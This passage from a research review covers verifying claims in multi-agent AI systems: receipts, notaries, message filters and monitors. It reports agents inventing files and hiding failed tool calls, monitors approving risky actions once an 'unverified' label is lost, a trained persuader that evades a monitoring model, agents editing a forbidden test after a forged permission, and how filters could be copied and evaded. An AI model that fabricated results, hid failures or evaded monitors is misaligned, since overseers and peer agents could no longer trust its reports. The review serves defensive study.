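| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was in the same folder | Answered from the other file | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | Invented the file and saved it | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
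| The file did not exist online | Invented the file and saved it | 45.0% | 0–70% |

The last two rows use a generous standard that treats an invented file as honest if the agent or the file gave any hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often invented files but labeled them, so it scored only 5% and 0%. Other agents invented medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested names and then analyzed them as if they had downloaded them. A peer that opened one of these files would still be misled. To detect this, it would need the file's provenance, the record of where the file came from.

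Because every task was rigged to fail, these rates show how agents report failures, not how often their reports are false in general. They still affect how much a peer should trust a report. If a peer expects 80% of runs to succeed and the agent hides 62.5% of its failures, a reported success should raise the peer's confidence only to about 86%.

Guo and colleagues also looked for causes in three of the models. Many tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list, and dropping this requirement cut unreported failures by 23 to 40 percentage points. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual lowered the rate of concealment on file-reading tasks from 64–83% to 25–50%. Both changes are easy and worth making, but neither makes an agent's report reliable enough to replace the tool output.

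### When a tool adds support to a claim

Even a genuine tool output may add no support to a claim. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) define a claim's warrant as the observations it rests on and the rules of inference that lead from them to the claim. A step adds warrant only if it introduces a new observation or a new rule whose correctness someone has independently established, such as a mathematical derivation. Semantic laundering occurs when a weakly supported claim passes through a trusted interface, such as a tool call, and the system then treats it as strongly supported although no step added warrant.

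They sort tools into three types. Observers report on the state of the world, computations transform existing observations by fixed rules, and generators produce new statements. The shop's traffic claim shows how this sorting works for three common tools.

A search tool is an observer, but it observes only what pages contain. If the author searches for update habits and finds the survey, the new observation is that a page with this sentence exists, which doesn't establish that the sentence is true. If the tool returns a summary written by a model instead of the page, it is partly a generator.

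A calculator adds a valid inference but no new observation. If the author guessed that 1% of customers still have old phones, the number of phones calculated from that percentage is also a guess.

Another language model is a generator, even when it serves as a tool. Suppose an agent calls a tool named "compatibility expert", which passes the question to a second model and returns "usage of the old format is negligible". Many agent frameworks would record this answer the same way as a database query result, although nobody has looked at the traffic. The same thing happens when one agent makes a claim, a second agent reads it and agrees, and the system marks the claim "validated".

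Romanchuk and Bondar also offer a theorem. If a system treats the outputs of agents and tools as the same kind of statement, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets model-written statements affect which claims it accepts, then claims can end up supporting themselves, however capable the models are. This conclusion follows largely from the assumptions, since a system that records opinions as observations already allows opinions to support each other.

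A second model may have learned something the first did not, and if it is usually right and makes different mistakes, its agreement is evidence. The argument therefore goes too far if it means that a second model's opinion is worthless. Romanchuk and Bondar exclude such evidence by definition, because they do not count a model's output as a validated inference. Their practical advice is sounder. A group should record what kind of tool produced each result and never file a model's opinion as an observation. Otherwise a persuader that lacks evidence can ask a model a leading question and have the answer recorded as evidence.

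### What happens when the label "unverified" disappears

Romanchuk and Bondar took no measurements. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured a closely related failure, in which a group passes a claim along but loses track of whether it was verified.

Hu tested monitors, which are models that approve or refuse the actions other agents propose. Each monitor saw 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with proper authorization, such as giving a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard. A note accompanied each action in one of four versions:

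- **No claim.** The note does not mention authorization.
- **Marked unverified.** "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized."
- **No label.** "This action is authorized."
- **Marked verified.** "VERIFIED: this action is authorized."

The table gives the approval rates of all eleven monitors. For the nine open models, the rate is the average probability the model assigned to approving. For the last two, which Hu accessed through their providers, it is the share of repeated runs in which the model approved.

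| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | No label | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 65% | 88% | 86% |
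| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |

Without the label, approval rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Every monitor approved the unlabeled claim at almost the same rate as a verified one, with a difference of less than 6 percentage points.

Seven of the eleven monitors approved more often when given a claim marked unverified than when given no claim. For Qwen2.5-3B, approval rose from 4% to 99%. A lenient acceptance rule relies on the "unverified" label, so it would give a persuader most of what it wants from such a model.

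The comparison removes the words "Planner-Agent asserts that" along with the label, so the label alone may not fully explain the difference. Tests of other wordings suggest that the label matters more than the attribution, at least for some models. A compressed version of Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of risky actions with a note recording only that the requester had reported the authorization, compared with 16% when the note included "UNVERIFIED". An explicit warning reduced approval to zero in all three models Hu tried it on.

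Hu also added unsupported authorization claims to requests from two existing safety benchmarks. Averaged over nine open models, approval rose from 16% to 30% for harmful prompts and from 53% to 74% for unsafe agent actions. These notes still attributed the claim to a supervisor, so the results show the effect of an unsupported claim more than the effect of a lost label.

### How ordinary agents lose the label

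The label can be lost without an attacker removing it. Hu had models summarize notes that contained the label, and about 10% to 13% of 60 summaries presented the authorization as fact, most of them from the smallest model. The status was lost far more often when models compressed notes for an agent's memory, in 36% to 90% of notes across five models. Llama-3.1-8B never lost it outright in the sample of summaries but lost it in 90% of its memory notes, so a model's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on the other.

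Hu then connected the parts so that one agent proposed an action with an unverified authorization, a second summarized the proposal, a third compressed the summary for memory, and a monitor decided whether to allow the action.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, label intact | Risky actions approved, full pipeline | Safe requests refused, label intact | Safe requests refused, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
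| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

The last two columns show that keeping the label also led monitors to refuse safe requests. The 16 safe requests were routine jobs, such as restarting a test server that was returning errors. Monitors that saw the label refused about half or more of them, and Qwen2.5-14B refused them all. The label made these monitors more likely to refuse any request, but did not help them tell risky actions from safe ones.

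Changes to the wording helped only in part:

- **Telling monitors to distrust unverified claims.** Hu instructed six monitors to count an action as authorized only if somebody had verified the authorization. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the lost label then made no difference. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it made more difference than before, and Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many safe requests whose authorization was marked verified.
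- **Using a better summarizer.** This preserved the wording of the status in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorization first and added the caveat at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim.
- **Putting the label back at the end of the note.** In the 15 cases per monitor where the pipeline had removed the status, this lowered approval by 15 to 27 points, to between 41% and 69%.

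Most of these models are small, and old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may summarize more faithfully. But Hu's pipeline contained no persuader. A persuader in a real group could repeat its claim without the label, even if no summary were careless.

### Status fields tied to each claim

Hu therefore recommends keeping the status outside the prose, in a structured field attached to the claim, but did not build such a system. One could work like this:

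1. A program gives each claim an identifier and a record with fields for its exact wording, its author, the check, the checker and the result.
2. Every claim starts as "unchecked". Only the checker can change this field, and the agent that made the claim cannot.
3. When an agent summarizes or stores the claim, the program carries the identifier along and attaches the current record to the new version.
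4. Before a decision, the acceptance rule reads the record itself instead of anyone's description of it.

A program has to do the copying, because models do not reliably preserve fields either. Hu put the status in a JSON field and had two models summarize the message. Qwen2.5-7B kept the status in 85% to 88% of cases, compared with 20% to 25% when it was in prose. Llama-3.1-8B kept it in every case when it was in prose, but in only 10% when it was in a field.

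The record should also name the check. Eight of Hu's eleven monitors approved more than 90% of the risky actions marked "VERIFIED", so the word could lead a monitor to treat a narrow check as a general endorsement. "Passed 40 test orders in the new format on version 12" is harder to misread. The record should also have a value for "the tool failed", since the results of Guo and colleagues suggest that agents may hide failures if the format gives them no way to report them.

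*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes a system that uses records of tool results to decide whether an agent may declare a task complete. The agent cannot write the requirements it has to meet. Each claim consists of the question it answers, a value, the identifiers of the tool results behind it, and the operation that turns those results into the value. The operation, such as a sum or a ratio, must come from a fixed list so that a program can repeat it.

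*Epistemic Guard* (2026) separates observation from opinion in software. It sorts information into seven kinds by origin, including statements a user has confirmed, results a tool has verified, and a model's own prose. The public interface cannot sign a model's prose or untrusted text from a tool, so an agent cannot use that interface to present either as a verified result.

A persuader could still attach a genuine record to the wrong claim, as when the shop's author presents last week's test result as a result for this week's code. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) links the exact words of a claim to the passage that supports it, the version of the source and the log of the run that produced the claim. Its check caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap one of these parts. Storing a valid citation and a valid log side by side without linking them caught only 18% of the attempts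 to move a receipt to another claim.

Hu and colleagues keep this check separate from whether the passage supports the claim, and their results show why. The system rejected all 144 altered receipts, but a simple word-matching rule accepted all 16 claims written to share words with a passage that did not support them. In a larger test, a stricter rule still accepted 7% of the unsupported claims. The method also assumes that the program recording the run does not falsify the record.

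### Repeatable runs

A peer that can repeat a run does not need to trust the report of it. To make this possible for an ordinary program, the author has to supply the exact version of the code, the inputs, the settings and any random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices). A query to a live system is harder to repeat because the data may have changed, so the author should save the data it returned. The peer still needs some assurance that the saved copy is genuine.

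A language model can also produce the same text again if the model, prompt, seed, software and hardware are the same. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, use this to check part of an answer without regenerating all of it. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the text so far, so a peer can start from the middle. It gives its own copy of the model the prompt and the answer up to that point, lets the model continue, and compares the result with the original passage. Generating a whole answer of 792 tokens took 32.1 seconds, while checking the last 50 took 2.6 seconds, about a twelfth of the time.

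Several peers can share the work. Suppose an answer has k segments, an agent has tampered with f of them, and each of q peers checks r segments at random. One peer misses the tampering if all its segments come from the k − f honest ones, so the probability that at least one peer finds it is

1 − [C(k − f, r) / C(k, r)]^q

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. With 20 segments, 2 of them altered, and ten peers checking 2 each, a single peer misses the tampering with probability 153/190, or about 81%. All ten miss it with probability (153/190)¹⁰, or about 11.5%, so the group detects it more than 88% of the time.

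Those ten peers regenerate 20 segments in total, as many as the answer contains. If they divided the segments among themselves, they would find the tampering every time for about the same effort. Choosing segments at random is still useful when the peers cannot coordinate, or when one of them might be working with the persuader and could falsely vouch for the segments assigned to it.

The main practical obstacle is differences in hardware. When Chong and colleagues generated text on one type of graphics processor and checked it on another, tiny rounding differences made genuine text fail the check. A group also needs its own copy of the model, which rules out most commercial models.

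A match proves that this model produced this text from this prompt. The check exposes an agent that swapped in a cheaper model or edited the output, but it does not show that the text is true. If the shop's author asked a model to argue that nobody uses the old format, peers could reproduce the argument word for word whether or not it was true.

### Signed tool receipts

When repeating a run is too slow or impossible, the tool's output can carry a signature. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, presents a system in which the runtime, the program that carries out a model's tool calls, signs a receipt for each one:

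1. The model asks for a tool, for example a search of a mailbox.
2. The runtime runs the tool and writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some extracted facts, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the data changes.
3. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
4. The model writes its answer, names the receipt behind each claim, and labels the claim as a tool output, an inference, an outside source, a finding that nothing exists, or an unsupported statement.
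5. A program looks up each receipt, checks its signature and compares the claim with it.

If the model claims to have found five emails but the receipt records three, the program flags the claim. Because the runtime keeps a receipt for every call, the program can also detect calls the model left out of its answer.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed cases, two thirds of which contained a planted error.

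| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4% of the clean cases and added less than 15 milliseconds per answer. It missed 6% of the invented tool calls, though in principle it should catch all of them, since an invented call has no receipt. Basu does not explain the misses, which may come from the difficulty of matching free prose to receipts.

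These results come from errors planted in otherwise correct answers, not from a model trying to evade the system. A dishonest model could label its inferences as tool outputs, but it could not produce a receipt for a call it never made. In Basu's published design, the signature covers the hashes but not the count or the extracted facts, which the program compares with the claims. A persuader that could edit stored receipts might exploit this gap, so a group that adopts the design should sign those fields too.

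Basu's runtime uses the same secret key to sign and check receipts, so any peer that could check a receipt could also forge one. *Epistemic Guard* uses public-key signatures, which are made with one key and checked with a different key that can be public.

A valid receipt proves that the runtime recorded this output from this tool. Basu lists problems it does not rule out: the tool may have returned wrong data, the model may have paraphrased the output misleadingly or reasoned badly from it, and someone may have stolen the key. The shop's author could get a valid receipt for the test of the new order format, but it would not be evidence about the old one.

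### Who should hold the key

Basu's receipts protect against a model that makes things up, but not against a dishonest operator, who controls the runtime and can sign false receipts to get its agent's proposal accepted. Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that this makes an agent's log a self-report, and that the service receiving the agent's call should sign the receipt instead. In the proposed protocol, Sello, the service signs a record of the call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond.

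Figuera acknowledges several limits. A service can collude with the operator, an agent that calls no service leaves no receipts, and the log can return some genuine receipts while withholding others. Services also have little reason to take part, and none had adopted Sello when Figuera wrote. Groups of agents face a further problem because the receipts are meant for the owner. Agents from other companies could read them only if the owner shared the contents, and a persuader's owner may share only the favorable ones.

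Commercial support for signing is limited too. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of four vendors offered some form of signing for tool calls or reasoning. Anthropic, for example, signs its models' reasoning so that its own systems can recognize the text when a developer sends it back. The signature protects Anthropic against altered text, but agents outside the company cannot verify it.

### Proving what a website returned

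Many claims rest on a page from a site that signs nothing. Ordinary web encryption, known as TLS, does not solve this. The agent and the site share the secret keys for their session, so the agent could invent a page and encrypt it just as the site would have. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, use a method called Web Proofs, which adds an independent notary and requires no change to the site:

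1. The agent and the notary open the encrypted connection together, so the agent cannot complete the session alone.
2. The agent reads the page, while the notary handles only encrypted data.
3. The notary signs a fingerprint of the session.
4. The agent shows a peer some or all of the page, and the peer checks it against the notary's signature and the site's identity.

Grigor and colleagues measured the delay on calls to commercial language models, which use the same kind of connection. The first message typically took 15% to 80% longer than a direct call. By the 32nd message of a conversation, when each call carried a long history, it took about two to eight times as long. A faster option is to send the traffic through a relay on protected hardware, which added at most about 20% to the time. The relay requires trusting that hardware with the unencrypted content, but this hardly matters when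 the content is a public page.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a variant in which the agent records the session itself and produces a zero-knowledge proof that certain data appeared in the site's response, without revealing anything else. Both approaches become harder when another program sits between the agent and the site, as it would if a group's coordinator made all the web requests. According to *TrustedARI* (2026), notary methods then tend to expose the content to the intermediary or require proofs that take a great deal of computation.

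A Web Proof establishes that a particular site sent particular text, provided the notary is honest. In the shop's case, it would remove the doubt about whether the author edited the survey in the shared folder. But the author can choose which parts of the page to reveal, and could prove that the publisher's page contains the 99% figure while hiding the words that limit it to people with automatic updates. Peers should therefore insist on seeing the whole passage. Grigor and colleagues also warn that an agent can reuse an old proof, such as one made before the publisher corrected the page. Even a fresh proof of the entire page would not make the survey any more reliable.

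## Groups that check messages before accepting them

A signed receipt or a working link affects a decision only if some agent looks at it before the group decides. A group can have every agent check messages for itself, route all messages through one checker, or check only when agents disagree or seem unsure.

### Who checks, and which claims

In *MADBench* (2026), a benchmark for the security of debates among agents, each agent first works on the task alone, gathering evidence with its own tools. It then sends the others its answer, its reasons, and a list of the tools it called with their unedited results. Each agent compares what it receives with what it found itself. Only a coordinating agent can take actions that change anything. Agents report their own tool results, so a dishonest agent could invent one, but peers that called the same tool would see the contradiction.

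A single checker saves work because it checks each claim once for the whole group, but a persuader that fools this checker has fooled everyone in the group.

The third arrangement saves effort by checking only some claims. In the debate system by Jeong and colleagues, both debaters search for new documents in every round, but a judge steps in only if they still disagree at the end.

The table applies the three arrangements to the shop's team, where three reviewers face three claims.

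| Arrangement | Number of checks | How a persuader can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Every peer checks for itself | 9 | Exploit a mistake that all peers tend to make |
| One checker filters every message | 3 | Fool or take over the checker |
| Checks start on disagreement or doubt | 0 to 3 | Win agreement before anyone objects |

Nine checks are worth the extra work only if the peers make different mistakes. Suppose each of five peers spots a false claim 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority spots it 84% of the time. If all five run the same model on the same document, they may succeed and fail together, and the figure stays close to 70%. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that agreement can overstate the evidence when agents share models, context or sources. They also point out that a checker that reads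 a single channel may miss a deception spread over several, while one that reads everything must be highly trusted.

A group that runs checks when its agents disagree should compare their first answers, before they exchange views, because Shu's panels of code reviewers were nearly unanimous after a single exchange.

### A filter that scores every message

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, built a filter in which a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads each message. Simple statistical models use its attention, meaning how strongly it weighs each word, to estimate the probability of six faults: factual error, contradiction, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor language. For factual error, the filter accepts messages that score below a lower cutoff and blocks those above an upper one. It sends the uncertain ones in between to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checks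 them with Google Search.

He and colleagues tested the filter on groups of four agents, which also ran Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows accuracy when all agents could talk to each other and one of them spread misinformation.

| Task | No attack, no filter | Attack, no filter | Attack, filter | No attack, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions | 60.4% | 36.1% | 53.2% | 57.4% |
| Programming | 71.3% | 47.3% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
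| General questions needing several steps | 67.8% | 52.9% | 59.6% | 65.1% |
| Mathematics | 56.2% | 43.2% | 50.2% | 55.4% |

The filter recovered between 45% and 70% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points. He et al. report a much larger effect for another attack, whose success rate on the physics questions fell from 94.6% to 23.5%. But that attack altered messages to make the group refuse the task, so the result is only weak evidence about persuasion.

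The system also keeps a record of each agent and removes any agent that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. This rule caught every attacker and removed no honest agent, but the attackers misbehaved all the time. A persuader that lied in only half of its messages would stay in the group. At the detection rates from the physics test, the filter would flag about 83% of its false messages and 10% of its honest ones, or about 46% overall. He and colleagues discuss attackers that behave well at first to build up trust, but did not test any.

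### How many true messages a filter loses

A filter's value depends on how many messages are false to begin with. He et al. report that their factual score, with a single cutoff, flags 91% of messages that contain a factual error and 33% of messages that do not. Both rates are for the attention score without the search.

Suppose a group exchanges 1,000 messages and a fifth of them are false.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
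|---|---|---|---|
| False messages | 18 | 182 | 200 |
| True messages | 536 | 264 | 800 |
| All messages | 554 | 446 | 1,000 |

Of the 554 messages the group accepts, 18 (about 3%) are false, compared with 20% before filtering. But the group also rejects 264 true messages, a third of all the true ones, and these make up 59% of its rejections.

If 1% of the messages are false, the filter flags 9 false messages and about 327 true ones, so 97% of the messages it flags are true. If a group punished every flagged agent, almost all the agents it punished would be honest.

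The filter therefore needs a second stage. Suppose the group sends all 446 flagged messages from the first example to a checker that is right 90% of the time. The checker restores about 238 true messages and wrongly lets through about 18 false ones. The group then loses only 26 true messages, or 3%, and 4.5% of what it accepts is false. The 90% is an assumption, since He and colleagues do not report how accurate their search-backed checker is.

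The 33% may also be somewhat inaccurate for ordinary messages, because He et al. measured it on a collection in which many of the messages without factual errors had some other fault, such as vague wording. The 91% comes from false statements, such as "Kim Jong-il is alive", that nobody had written to get past this filter. A persuader who was trying to get past it would probably succeed more often.

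### Filters that correct messages

A filter that blocks a whole message also discards whatever was true in it. Two other defenses try to correct the false parts and pass the rest on.

*Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) presents ARGUS, which places a corrective agent on the busiest channels between agents. This agent checks each message sentence by sentence against its own knowledge and rewrites anything it considers false. It also guesses what the attacker wants the group to believe. In the next round, ARGUS moves the corrective agent to the channels whose messages come closest to that goal.

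The test used 108 realistic tasks, each with several plausible but false arguments. The attackers planted these arguments in one agent's instructions, one agent's tools or the group's shared database. Without an attack, the groups completed 87% of the tasks. The table gives the share completed under attack, averaged over the three ways of planting the arguments.

| Agents' model | No defense | Agents told to re-examine information themselves | ARGUS |
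|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | 82.6% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.0% | 69.5% | 72.4% |

Telling every agent to be critical gained at most 2 points, while the separate corrective agent gained 4 to 11. This suggests that a dedicated checker works better than peers that each check for themselves, though ARGUS also used far more computation. None of these agents looked anything up to check a claim.

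*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, which checks every agent's message after each round. A language model labels each sentence as correct or wrong, assigns the label a confidence value, and writes a correction for each sentence labeled wrong. If the confidence values for an agent's sentences labeled wrong add up to more than 0.3, STAR treats the agent as a suspect, adds the corrections to its message, and excludes it from the final vote.

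Luo and colleagues tested groups of five agents, two of them malicious, on 400 questions each about general knowledge, common sense and logic. The two attackers could read each other's last message. Each then either backed its partner's argument for the wrong answer or, if that argument seemed weak, added a new one. All agents in a group ran the same model.

| Questions | Model | No defense | STAR |
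|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen-Plus | 72% | 86% |
| General knowledge | GPT-5 Nano | 39% | 80% |
| Common sense | Qwen-Plus | 54% | 83% |
| Common sense | GPT-5 Nano | 8% | 60% |
| Logic | Qwen-Plus | 43% | 74% |
| Logic | GPT-5 Nano | 7% | 41% |

With GPT-3.5 Turbo as a third model, average accuracy under attack was 30% without a defense and 70% with STAR. Excluding suspected agents from the vote without correcting their messages raised accuracy only to 42%, while correcting the messages without excluding anyone raised it to 63%. Most of the benefit therefore came from correcting the messages that the honest agents read.

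Luo and colleagues report that STAR identified more than 70% of the malicious agents. This figure does not measure how many honest agents lost their vote, and with a limit as low as 0.3, an agent can lose its vote over a single doubtful sentence. They also tested another defense, G-Safeguard, which uses a trained network to pick out suspicious agents and cut them off without checking whether their claims are true. It averaged 59% under the same attack and beat STAR on the logic questions with GPT-5 Nano. A group can therefore benefit considerably from just recognizing who is trying to mislead it, at least when attackers are as persistent as these.

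### Outside evidence or a second opinion

The model that checks sentences in STAR cannot search or run anything, so its verdict is another model's opinion. The results show that an opinion from outside the debate can protect a group, but not whether checking against documents or tests would. Luo and colleagues name outside knowledge as a next step. The filter by He and colleagues uses a search engine, but only for messages in the uncertain range. They report no run with the search switched off, so their figures don't show how much it contributed.

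Li and colleagues come closest to separating the two. In one version of their experiment, they gave the corrective agent the correct information about each planted falsehood. They scored the group's final output from 0 to 10 by how closely it matched what the attacker wanted. Averaged over the three ways of planting arguments, the score was 4.7 with no defense, 3.4 with ARGUS, and 3.2 when ARGUS also had the correct information. Without an attack, it was about 1.3.

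Knowing the truth therefore helped only slightly more than relying on the agent's own opinion. The test's design makes this result likely, because Li and colleagues define misinformation as content that contradicts what models learned in training, and a second model can correct such errors from memory. A second model has no memory of the shop's network traffic, so it could only guess whether the traffic claim is true.

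The remaining gap between 3.2 and 1.3 also shows that even a checker that knows the truth has to reach the other agents and convince them. ARGUS covers only some channels, and its corrections are themselves written to persuade. Peers that cannot check a correction have to choose between two agents that both sound confident, so an evidence requirement should apply to the checker's messages too.

Parmar and colleagues more cleanly isolated the value of running code, but their critic was honest. None of these trials compares the same checker with and without access to outside evidence when a persuader lies about facts the models could not already know.

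### Warnings without a checker

The easiest defense is to tell agents that someone may be misleading them. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works when no agent has a tool for checking. A leader agent calculated the pressure loss in a water pipe with help from an advisor that tried to mislead it. The calculation needs a friction factor, which for slow, smooth flow is 64 divided by a quantity called the Reynolds number. The advisor insisted on 25 instead of 64, which gives a pressure loss of 0.125 pascals instead of the correct 0.32.

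The leader ran on GPT-4o mini, and each version of the experiment had at least 30 trials. With no warning, the leader accepted the wrong value every time. When told to beware of misleading advice, it rejected the wrong value in 47% of trials. A stronger warning, that the advisor's suggestions had proved wrong before, raised this to 63%, though with so few trials the difference could be chance. When the warning only described the advisor as "imprecise", the rejection rate fell to about 30%. Dropping the instruction to be concise helped more than rewording the warning, raising the rejection rate to up to 87%. Wiesmeier and colleagues suspect that a leader that writes more is more likely to work out the problem itself before accepting advice.

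A warning makes an agent more suspicious without showing it which claims are false, so warnings have the same weakness as stubbornness. When all the advisors were honest, the warned leader kept looking for a misleading one, and more discussions ended without a decision. Groups with only honest advisors did worse than a group in which an honest advisor spoke first and a misleading one second.

The order of speaking also mattered. When the leader had one honest and one misleading advisor, it adopted the wrong answer in 30% of trials if the misleading advisor spoke first and in none if the honest one did. An operator who knows which agent to trust can simply have that agent speak first, but in most groups with a hidden persuader, nobody knows which agent to trust.

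The stronger models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, never adopted the wrong value for this problem even without a checker, presumably because the correct formula is in textbooks on the subject. But GPT-4o still gave the correct answer in only 62% of trials. Studies that count only how often an agent rejects bad advice therefore don't measure how well it solves the problem.

### Whether agents check without being told

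A group would hardly need a rule requiring checks if capable agents already checked each other's claims. Two studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about whether they do.

Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave groups of three agents software-repair tasks that they could not fully solve because one test required wrong behavior and they were not allowed to change it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash and shared a message board. When one agent posted a diagnosis pointing to a specific line, the others usually opened the relevant file or test before agreeing or changing course. In one group, Sol found the contradiction, Fable confirmed it and reported it to a human, and Gemini confirmed it again before finishing. Groups with all three models identified the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for groups of three Sol agents.

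Zhang gives no figure for how often agents checked, and nobody planted a false diagnosis on the board. The closest thing to a persuader was a forged message, sent to single agents in separate runs, that gave them permission to change the forbidden test. They changed it in 3 of 52 runs, two of which involved Sol with a full set of editing tools.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents checked less than single agents did. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep costs low. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

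With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's program. With two older models, the gap was 5 points or less. The Mythos teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they noticed. Across five models, at least one agent noticed the harm in an average of only 27% of team runs. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the figure was 7%.

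Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. They observed whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, where the result was not statistically significant. The researchers did not assign the behaviors, so even the sepsis result does not prove that more testing would have closed the gap.

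Both findings can be true because the agents had different things to check. Zhang's agents all worked on the same problem, and a posted diagnosis named a line that any of them could look up in one step. The answer also determined what the agent should do next. In the sepsis teams, each programmer was responsible for one part, and the fault appeared only when someone ran the whole program, which took more work and which no agent was assigned to do. The studies also used different models and group sizes, and neither tested this explanation directly.

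If this is right, the reviewers in the shop's team would probably open the manual page and run the author's test even without a rule requiring it, because the author has given them both. They would be less likely to ask whether the whole system still receives every order. A persuader can exploit this by making its specific claims accurate and leaving the falsehood in an assumption that no single agent is responsible for.

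Adding reviewers did not reliably help the sepsis teams, whether each programmer had its own reviewer, the programmers reviewed each other or the manager reviewed everyone. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. But naming one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points, and by 32 when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements at the start. No agent in these teams was trying to mislead the others, so the result shows how to get checks done, but not whether they would withstand a persuader. A group that relies on evidence should at least name the agent that has to check each decisive claim.

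### Cost and delay

Luo and colleagues counted the tokens that models read and wrote per question. A debate used about 17,700 tokens without a defense, about 36,000 with STAR and about 135,600 with ARGUS, nearly eight times the undefended total. ARGUS reached an average accuracy of only 48% in that test, compared with 70% for STAR, so a defense that uses more tokens does not necessarily work better.

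The delay also depends on the method. Computing He and colleagues' attention score took 0.41 seconds per message, while asking a language model to rate each message in words took 11.7 seconds. In a debate with 15 messages (five agents over three rounds), checking them one after another would add about 6 seconds with the first method and about 3 minutes with the second, not counting time spent searching. A group can shorten the delay by checking messages in parallel, but the discussion still has to wait for the results.

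### When the persuader convinces the checker

A checker that reads the persuader's argument can be persuaded by it too. *Persuasion from Within* trained an insider to choose messages by predicting how its peers would react. A language model monitoring the discussions flagged this insider in 13% of debates, compared with 59% for an earlier trained persuader. Training against a simulated group therefore made the persuader both more convincing and harder to recognize. The attack also still worked against existing defenses for groups with dishonest members.

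Retraining the honest agents on examples of the attack largely removed the attack's effect. But this training rewards an agent for giving the answer it would have given without the persuader, even when that answer was wrong, so the training may just make agents more stubborn.

In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a checker only narrowly caught a malicious agent's false conclusion. The question was why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium, and the right answer was "concert". The malicious agent argued for "building" in three sentences. The first two said that the building needs power for its lights and sound system, and they passed with confidence values of 0.95 and 0.90. The checker labeled the conclusion as wrong, but with a confidence of only 0.40, just above the limit of 0.3. With a limit of 0.5, the whole message would have passed.

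He and colleagues argue that attackers cannot tune their messages to get past the filter, because they cannot see its scores. That protection seems weak, because the filter uses an open model to read messages and its training examples are public. An attacker could build a close copy of the filter and test messages on it.

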